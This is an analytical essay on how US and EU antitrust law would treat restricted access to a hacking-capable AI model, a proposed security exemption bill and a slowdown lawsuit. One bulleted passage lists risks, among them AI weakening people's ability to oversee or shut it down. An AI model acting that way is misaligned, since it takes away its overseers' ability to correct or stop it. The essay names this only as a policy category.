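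*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the best precedent for a company that a rival refuses to deal with. One firm owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller firm, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket to all four. The larger firm then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands, partly because the larger firm had given up sales and annoyed its own customers, apparently to hurt a competitor.

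The Court became much more cautious in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A telecommunications law required Verizon to share its network with rivals, and a customer of one rival accused it of deliberately filling rivals' orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim. Verizon had never chosen to share this part of its network, so its reluctance didn't suggest that it was sacrificing profit to harm anyone. The Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and make judges set prices. It described *Aspen* as near the outer limit of liability under section 2.

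Lawyers disagree about how much of *Aspen* survives. Kades, then a Justice Department official, argued that companies have greatly exaggerated the effect of *Trinko*. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter 2026) cites *Viamedia*, a 2020 case in which a federal appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims over refusing to deal with rivals.

Most companies outside Glasswing were in the same position as Verizon's rivals, since Anthropic had never sold them Mythos Preview. A company that Anthropic admits and later removes would be closer to Highlands. Anthropic has cut off a customer for competitive reasons before. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes how Anthropic ended Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup, which made an AI coding tool. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That reason is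 understandable, but it could count against Anthropic in court if the company had a monopoly.

One way to apply *Aspen* is to ask whether a refusal would pay even if it didn't hurt a competitor. Let m be the yearly profit from selling access to a company, v the cost of vetting and monitoring it, q the chance that someone misuses its access in a year, and L what that misuse would cost the developer. Refusing makes sense by itself if

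v + q × L > m.

Suppose m is $2 million, v is $300,000 and L is $50 million, all invented figures. If q is 1%, serving the company costs $800,000 and the developer is turning down $1.2 million, which looks suspicious. If q is 5%, serving it costs $2.8 million and the refusal is sensible. The break-even point is q = 3.4%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so a judge would have to rely heavily on what the developer's staff wrote at the time. The test also leaves out harm to third parties, so a refusal that loses the developer money may still be good for everyone else.

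Some people suspected that Anthropic restricted access because it couldn't serve more customers. Lee's *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* reports that Anthropic said safety was its only motive. A shortage of computing power would be a good defense under section 2, because a new customer's use would displace an existing one's and m would be close to zero. But if Anthropic's files showed that capacity was the real reason, a judge might stop believing what it said about safety.

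An excluded company could also argue that the model was an "essential facility". Under the usual test, as given by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, a monopolist must control the facility, a competitor must be unable to duplicate it, the monopolist must have denied access, and providing access must have been feasible. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court pointed out that it had never endorsed this doctrine.

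All these claims also require monopoly power, which Anthropic probably didn't have. Courts rarely find monopoly power in a firm with less than half the market, and they expect the firm's position to last. A plaintiff could define the market as models that can write complex exploits, and Anthropic may briefly have had a very large share of that market. But a lead that disappears within a year is a poor basis for a monopoly case.

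European law is somewhat more favorable to the excluded company. CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Facilities* (2023) notes that European lawyers use the term "refusal to supply". In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's national home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice said that a dominant firm must share such a facility only if it is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant, and the refusal has no objective justification. The newspaper could deliver by post or sell through shops, so its claim would probably fail.

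In 2025, the same court took a different approach in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to support an Italian app for charging electric cars. The court held that an app maker doesn't have to prove that a platform is indispensable if the platform's owner built it for outsiders to use. A refusal can be an abuse if it makes the app less attractive to consumers and harms competition. The owner can justify refusing if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. Otherwise it must develop a way to support the app within a reasonable time, and it may charge for the work.

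Claude is much more like Android Auto than like a newspaper's delivery network, because Anthropic sells it for other companies to build on. If Anthropic were dominant, it could probably have defended the April restriction on security grounds, but not an indefinite delay in developing safer ways to give access.

### Safety as a defense

In American law, a company can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this in a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978. Its ethics code forbade engineers to bid against each other on price, because low bids might lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and the rule of reason only allows arguments about an agreement's effect on competition. The AP decision quotes an older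 ruling that the Sherman Act cannot "be evaded by good motives".

The partners would therefore lose if they argued that security is too important for small firms to compete in. They would do better to argue that the model could not have been sold at all without the restriction. In *Northwest*, the Court cited an earlier case in which it had refused to automatically condemn limits on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between its teams. Anthropic could say that its realistic choice in April was to release Mythos Preview to a vetted group or to nobody. On that argument, restricted release put a new product on the market, which benefits competition as well as security.

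The safety argument justifies vetting, but not every refusal. If a small company passed the same checks as CrowdStrike and the group still refused it, safety would not explain the refusal. A judge would also ask whether a less restrictive rule would have worked. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards a week after writing that no developer had good enough ones, which would help a plaintiff argue that Anthropic could have widened access sooner.

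European courts can consider safety more directly. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule limited competition, but the bar could reasonably think it necessary to keep lawyers independent. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two swimmers who had failed a drug test challenged the anti-doping rules as a restraint on competition. The court accepted that the rules served fair sport and asked only whether they went further than necessary, and the swimmers hadn't shown that the permitted level of the drug was too low.

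A rule that only vetted companies may use a model with hacking ability would have a good chance under this approach, as long as the vetting is no stricter than the danger requires. But in its 2023 ruling on football's proposed Super League, the court said that this defense isn't available for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. An agreement to exclude a company because it is a rival would fail on both continents.

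### When officials approve

Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with American officials before announcing Glasswing. Since June, the government has also helped decide who gets new models. A developer might assume that it can't be punished for doing what the government wanted.

The oil companies in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) also assumed that official approval would protect them. During the Depression, they bought up small refiners' surplus gasoline to keep prices from falling, and said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that officials couldn't give immunity by encouraging or tolerating a plan. Congress had passed a law under which companies could get formal approval, but these companies hadn't used it. Similarly, under *Silver*, a law that doesn't mention antitrust displaces the Sherman Act only as far as necessary for that law to work.

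The export-control order in June was binding, so a customer could hardly accuse Anthropic of a boycott for obeying it. But no law required Anthropic to keep coordinating with the government after that order ended, or OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Neither company has antitrust immunity for those decisions. The June executive order doesn't provide any, and a president can't repeal the Sherman Act. Official involvement may still be useful evidence that a developer's security concerns were real.

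A company that wants to keep out a competitor is safer from antitrust liability if it goes through the government. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that businesses can lobby officials for something that hurts their competitors without violating antitrust law, even if that is their whole purpose. If CrowdStrike persuaded Anthropic to refuse a rival access, both companies could be liable, but CrowdStrike probably wouldn't be liable for persuading an official to block the rival. Giving officials more say over access may therefore make it harder to punish companies that use government influence to shut out rivals.

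### A browser maker and a security vendor

An imaginary company can illustrate each of Singh's two examples. One makes a browser with a few million users and was refused the access that Google had. The other sells security testing to mid-sized businesses and was refused the access that CrowdStrike had.

| | Browser maker | Security vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Web browsers | Security products and services for businesses |
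| Harm | Its flaws stay open longer than Chrome's, so cautious customers leave | Its tests are slower and find less, so it loses contracts |
| Justification | Few people depend on its code, and it may not be able to keep the model secure | A dishonest employee or an intruder could turn the model on its clients |
| Less restrictive alternative | Outside experts scan its code and send it the findings | A few vetted employees use the model on monitored accounts |

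The browser maker's claim is weak. Anthropic doesn't sell a browser, so it gains nothing from weakening one. Google might benefit, but the browser maker would need evidence that Google influenced the decision. It would also have to show harm to competition and not just to itself, but users could still choose between Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox, whose makers all had access.

The harm also depends on how the company built its browser. Many small browsers use Chromium, the open-source code beneath Chrome, and receive Google's fixes for free, but a company that wrote its own browser engine does not. Anthropic could have offered such a company a scan by outside experts without giving the company's staff access to the model. If a court got as far as weighing alternatives, this would be the browser maker's best argument.

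The security vendor has a better claim because the model directly improves what it sells and Anthropic competes with it through Claude Security, which had Mythos 5 before outside firms could apply to use it in their own scanners. A developer that is both supplier and competitor has a motive to refuse. But the vendor would probably lose an American case over the April refusal, because Anthropic lacked lasting monopoly power and had never supplied it with Mythos. The vendor's chances would improve considerably if CrowdStrike had objected to its application. They would also improve if Anthropic had given the vendor access, let it build a product and then cut it off, though the vendor would still have to prove monopoly power. In Europe, the vendor could rely on the Android Auto ruling, but only after proving that Anthropic was dominant.

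Singh suggests that partners could promise to use the model only to make their systems resilient, not to improve what they sell. JPMorganChase could easily keep that promise, but CrowdStrike couldn't, because its customers pay for security and any flaw it fixes in its own software makes the product better. It would be more practical to judge every security company that applies by the same published criteria.

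No court has decided whether a restricted release like Glasswing violates antitrust law. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a customer that lost access sued the government rather than Anthropic. The official inquiries described in *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) concern chip designs and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

Such a case may not help an excluded company, largely because antitrust cases usually take years and the partners' head start lasted months. A judge could order access sooner, but few judges would want to force Anthropic to give a hacking model to a company it distrusted. The security vendor could still sue for three times its losses, but it would have to prove how many contracts it lost because it lacked the model rather than because CrowdStrike is bigger and better known.

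## The 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption for AI security

American courts don't accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition, so two AI developers that agreed to hold back a dangerous model would be taking a serious legal risk. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R) and Representatives Bob Latta (R) and George Whitesides (D) introduced a bill to reduce that risk. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain dangers from AI or agree to delay or limit a model's release.

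### What the bill would allow

Both exemptions apply only to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", which means the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

- be stolen, copied, weaponized or deployed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or "offensive cyber" weapon
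- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
- weaken people's ability to oversee the AI or shut it down
- improve AI, without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four countries

A model like Mythos Preview easily fits the second item because it can write working exploits, although the bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon". The list would also mostly settle whether companies can tell each other how to get around a model's safeguards, which the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing act leaves unclear.

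Under the first exemption, companies could exchange information and "assistance", which includes software, data and staff, without notifying anyone. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. For example, if Google learned that a competitor's new model had failed a safety test, it would have to keep the news from the staff who schedule its own launches.

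The second exemption covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Before acting on one, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need the Department's approval, and there is no waiting period, so they could start the same day. They wouldn't have to set an end date.

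In both cases, security must be the "exclusive purpose", meaning that at most an insubstantial part of what the companies do can serve another purpose. A company that is sued would have to prove this, and its good faith, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). This is a serious constraint because nearly any limit on access brings some commercial benefit, and a judge or jury would have to decide whether the labs had wanted that benefit. A careful lawyer couldn't be sure of the answer in advance, so the bill would leave much of the uncertainty it is meant to remove.

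The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. A company left off a shared access list might therefore never learn that the list existed. If it sued, it could probably see the notice, since the labs would need to show they had sent one. But it would need some evidence of an agreement before it could sue.

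The Attorney General could get an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the Attorney General could still get one by showing that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. This second ground could help if, for instance, a shared list left out the maker of software that most hospitals use and so might expose more people than it protected. But harm to competition doesn't count on this ground, so the Attorney General couldn't use it to stop an agreement that reduced the risk slightly and damaged competition badly.

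### The missing prohibitions

The bill states that its information-sharing clause doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolization, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. It has no such statement for the clause on limiting release. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists price-fixing and boycotts among the conduct that would stay illegal, but doesn't mention this difference between the two clauses.

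The lack of a ban on boycotts has a reasonable explanation, since an agreement to limit access always shuts somebody out and a flat ban might cancel the whole clause. That doesn't explain why the ban on price-fixing and market division is missing too, and a court could conclude that Congress left it out on purpose.

Labs that fixed a price would probably still lose, because they would struggle to prove that charging more had only a security purpose. Dividing customers would be easier to defend. If Anthropic agreed to serve only banks and OpenAI only power companies, each lab could see everything its customers did with a hacking model. That would make it easier to catch someone who split an attack between two services to avoid notice, which is a genuine security reason for an arrangement that is normally illegal per se. But a bank that disliked Anthropic's price could not switch to OpenAI.

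Two labs that both sell code scanners could also agree that independent scanner companies are too risky to supply. The labs would have the burden of proof, but they would control most of the evidence about their reasons.

Congress could close most of this gap fairly easily by applying the bans on price-fixing and market division to both clauses, and by allowing joint limits on access only if the labs ignore whether an applicant competes with them. The Associated Press had to follow a similar rule after it lost its antitrust case in 1945.

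### The case for an exemption

Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, make the supporters' case in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They start with distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's answers. According to Senator Schiff's office, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Each American lab sees only the part of such a campaign that reaches its own servers. Together, the labs could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of questions.

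Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. He testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. The industry wants an exemption, so it has a reason to emphasize these concerns. But his testimony is more specific than the usual complaint that lawyers are nervous, and it is a good argument for the information-sharing clause.

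The argument for joint limits on release is separate. Attackers and imitators need access to only one model of a given ability, so the head start lasts only as long as the shortest restriction. If n labs have comparable models and lab i restricts its own for dᵢ months, defenders get a head start of at most

min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ).

Suppose one lab restricts its model for six months and another for one month. Defenders get a one-month head start, and the first lab gives up five more months of sales without extending it. If the first lab expects this, it will release early too. An agreement could get both labs to wait six months.

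Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If he is right, even a public model with safeguards against hacking can help someone build a model without them. That would strengthen the case for restricting models before general release, but only if every lab with a comparable model restricts its own too.

The original Glasswing partners got their head start without any known agreement between labs, partly because Mythos Preview was ahead of its competitors. An agreement to limit release would be more useful when several labs reach a new capability at about the same time. Even then, it couldn't extend the head start past the point when a foreign developer caught up on its own, so the formula should include foreign labs too.

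Schnabel and Crane give a more modest example that is easier to defend. Several labs might want to give government testers more than the 30 days in the June executive order, but each might fear losing customers if it waited alone. They could agree on the extra time without discussing who would get the models afterwards.

Supporters accept that joint limits could look like an agreement to restrict output, which a court might automatically rule illegal. They want a statute because the antitrust agencies' formal reviews are often slow, and guidance wouldn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. Congress passed an exemption 20 months after the agencies issued their 2014 statement on cybersecurity.

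Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint announcement about cryptography in December gives this view some support, since they had no new exemption. However, they weren't agreeing to withhold a product.

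### The case against

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was speaking for himself. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for permission to coordinate a slowdown, but Ferguson didn't name the company.

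The administration went further in October, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a "moat" is an advantage that protects a company from competitors. AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for slowing down development. The request was broader than sharing information on distillation, but the Schiff–Banks bill could still cover it because the bill's second clause includes limits on development and training.

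Opposition also came from outside the administration. Huamani reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She said self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" and called on Congress to help regulate AI (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

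One concern about an exemption is that it could allow an output cartel, in which competitors agree to sell less so that they can charge more. A limit on access to a hacking model could work this way. This concern is more concrete than suspicion about the companies' motives, which doesn't prove that an exemption would do harm.

Suppose that the number of organizations, Q, that will buy access depends on the yearly price p, in thousands of dollars:

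p = 100 − Q/100.

In this example, two labs have equally good models, and serving a customer costs almost nothing. If each lab chooses how many customers to admit, taking the other lab's number as given, each will admit about 3,333. The table compares this with two agreements. The figures are invented, though the last list is about as long as Glasswing's.

| How the labs decide | Organizations admitted | Yearly price | Combined revenue |
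|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 6,667 | $33,000 | $222 million |
| Together, to make the most money | 5,000 | $50,000 | $250 million |
| Together, to keep access very limited | 200 | $98,000 | $20 million |

The most profitable agreement cuts access by only a quarter and raises the price by half. The labs could easily describe it as slightly stricter vetting. A list of 200 organizations would cost them over 90% of their revenue, so security would be a much more believable motive. A mild joint restriction therefore deserves more suspicion than a severe one, at least on these grounds. (A short list could still be profitable if it kept out companies that compete with the labs' own security products.)

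The bill requires labs to tell the Justice Department the scope of a restriction, but not how it will affect their revenue. Requiring them to disclose the effect on revenue as well would help officials tell the second kind of agreement from the third.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked unnamed antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that coordinate a slower rollout. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to asking agencies to weigh competition against safety, because they lack the expertise and the Supreme Court may have ruled it out in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. A third preferred regulating the developers directly. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only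 selected answers, so this isn't a proper survey, but it shows that doubts about an exemption aren't limited to people who distrust AI companies.

The agencies can change guidance quickly as the technology changes, and they could reasonably start with distillation. But guidance wouldn't protect two labs from a private lawsuit if they agreed on a common release date. If Congress wants to allow such agreements, it will have to pass a statute. If it doesn't want to allow them, guidance on information sharing may be enough.

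### The attempt to use the defense bill

Schiff and Banks first tried to attach their proposal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to the Congressional Record, the Senate received their amendment on July 13, 2026, but did not take it up that day. Its clause on limiting release was narrower than the one in the bill they introduced ten days later. The amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay, while the bill also protects the agreement to delay. Under the amendment, two labs could have discussed a delay but would have been less sure that they could legally agree to one.

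Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when the Chamber was still asking its experts whether an exemption was necessary. The politics had become harder since July, when the sponsors presented the proposal largely as a defense against China and their backers included Google and the Software Information Industry Association. After Amodei's essay in September, it was hard to discuss any exemption without also discussing whether the largest AI companies should be allowed to slow down together.

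### The slowdown lawsuit

The essay also led to a lawsuit. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for those services.

The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12. Huamani reports that Amodei published his essay that day, urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development and strengthening safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly expressed approval. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable than they would have been under competition.

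Amodei had recognized the legal problem, writing that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it wouldn't have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can present this as a decision to go ahead without permission. OpenAI could answer that it meant its own safety work, and cite Altman's support for a federal framework with consistent safety requirements.

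An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if they make it in public, so the openness of the exchange is no defense. It is harder for the plaintiffs to show that the executives agreed on something definite, because four people can each think that AI should advance more slowly without promising to delay any particular model. The plaintiffs would also need to show what their subscriptions would have included if the companies had kept competing fully, which nobody outside those companies is likely to know.

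The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on September 19. The case is at an early stage and the allegations remain untested. Class actions of this kind usually take years.

The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. The Schiff–Banks bill would probably not have protected what happened on September 12, because it requires companies to notify the Justice Department before they coordinate a delay. To use the exemption, the four labs would have had to write down which risk they were responding to and what each would hold back. Such a notice would have been better than an exchange of essays and social media posts, although the labs' subscribers couldn't have read it.

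### One lab's list and two labs' list

The bill would make little difference to a lab that chooses its own partners and a large difference to labs that choose partners together.

| | One lab chooses alone | Two labs agree on a common list |
|---|---|---|
| Law today | Usually legal | Possibly an illegal boycott, and hard to defend on safety grounds |
| Law under the bill | Nearly the same | Legal if the labs give notice and can prove an exclusive security purpose |
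| Notice to the Justice Department | Unnecessary for a decision made alone | Required before they start |
| Options for a company they refuse | Apply to the other lab | Use a weaker or open-weight model, or sue |

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners in April. If Anthropic alone decided to refuse a company, that company could bring only a monopoly claim. The bill wouldn't affect such a claim, because the bill covers only cooperation between at least two organizations. It would give the partners a clearer right to tell each other about weaknesses in the model itself, as well as the flaws they found with it.

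The bill could matter if a partner influenced the list. Suppose CrowdStrike told Anthropic that a rival security firm was careless, and the two agreed to keep it off the list. They could notify the Justice Department and claim the exemption. CrowdStrike would have trouble proving that it cared only about security, since it would also win customers. But the rival couldn't invoke the bill's ban on boycotts, which in the current text applies only to information sharing.

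Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agree that neither will give its best hacking model to anyone outside a common list of 300 organizations. Today, a security vendor not on the list could sue over a concerted refusal to deal, and the labs couldn't defend themselves just by showing that the list made people safer. Under the bill, the vendor would lose if the labs convinced the court that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, even if the list put the vendor out of business.

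The common list would also stop a company that Anthropic refused from getting access through OpenAI, even if Anthropic had misjudged the company. The labs might do better to agree only on how long to restrict their models and let each choose its own partners. The length of the head start depends on the release date, and the labs can agree on that date without having the same customers.

A common list does have one security advantage, because an attacker refused by one lab can't simply try the other. But the labs could get much of this benefit by sharing evidence about accounts they have caught misusing a model. Each lab would then decide for itself whether to refuse the account, so an innocent company refused by one lab could still explain itself to the other.
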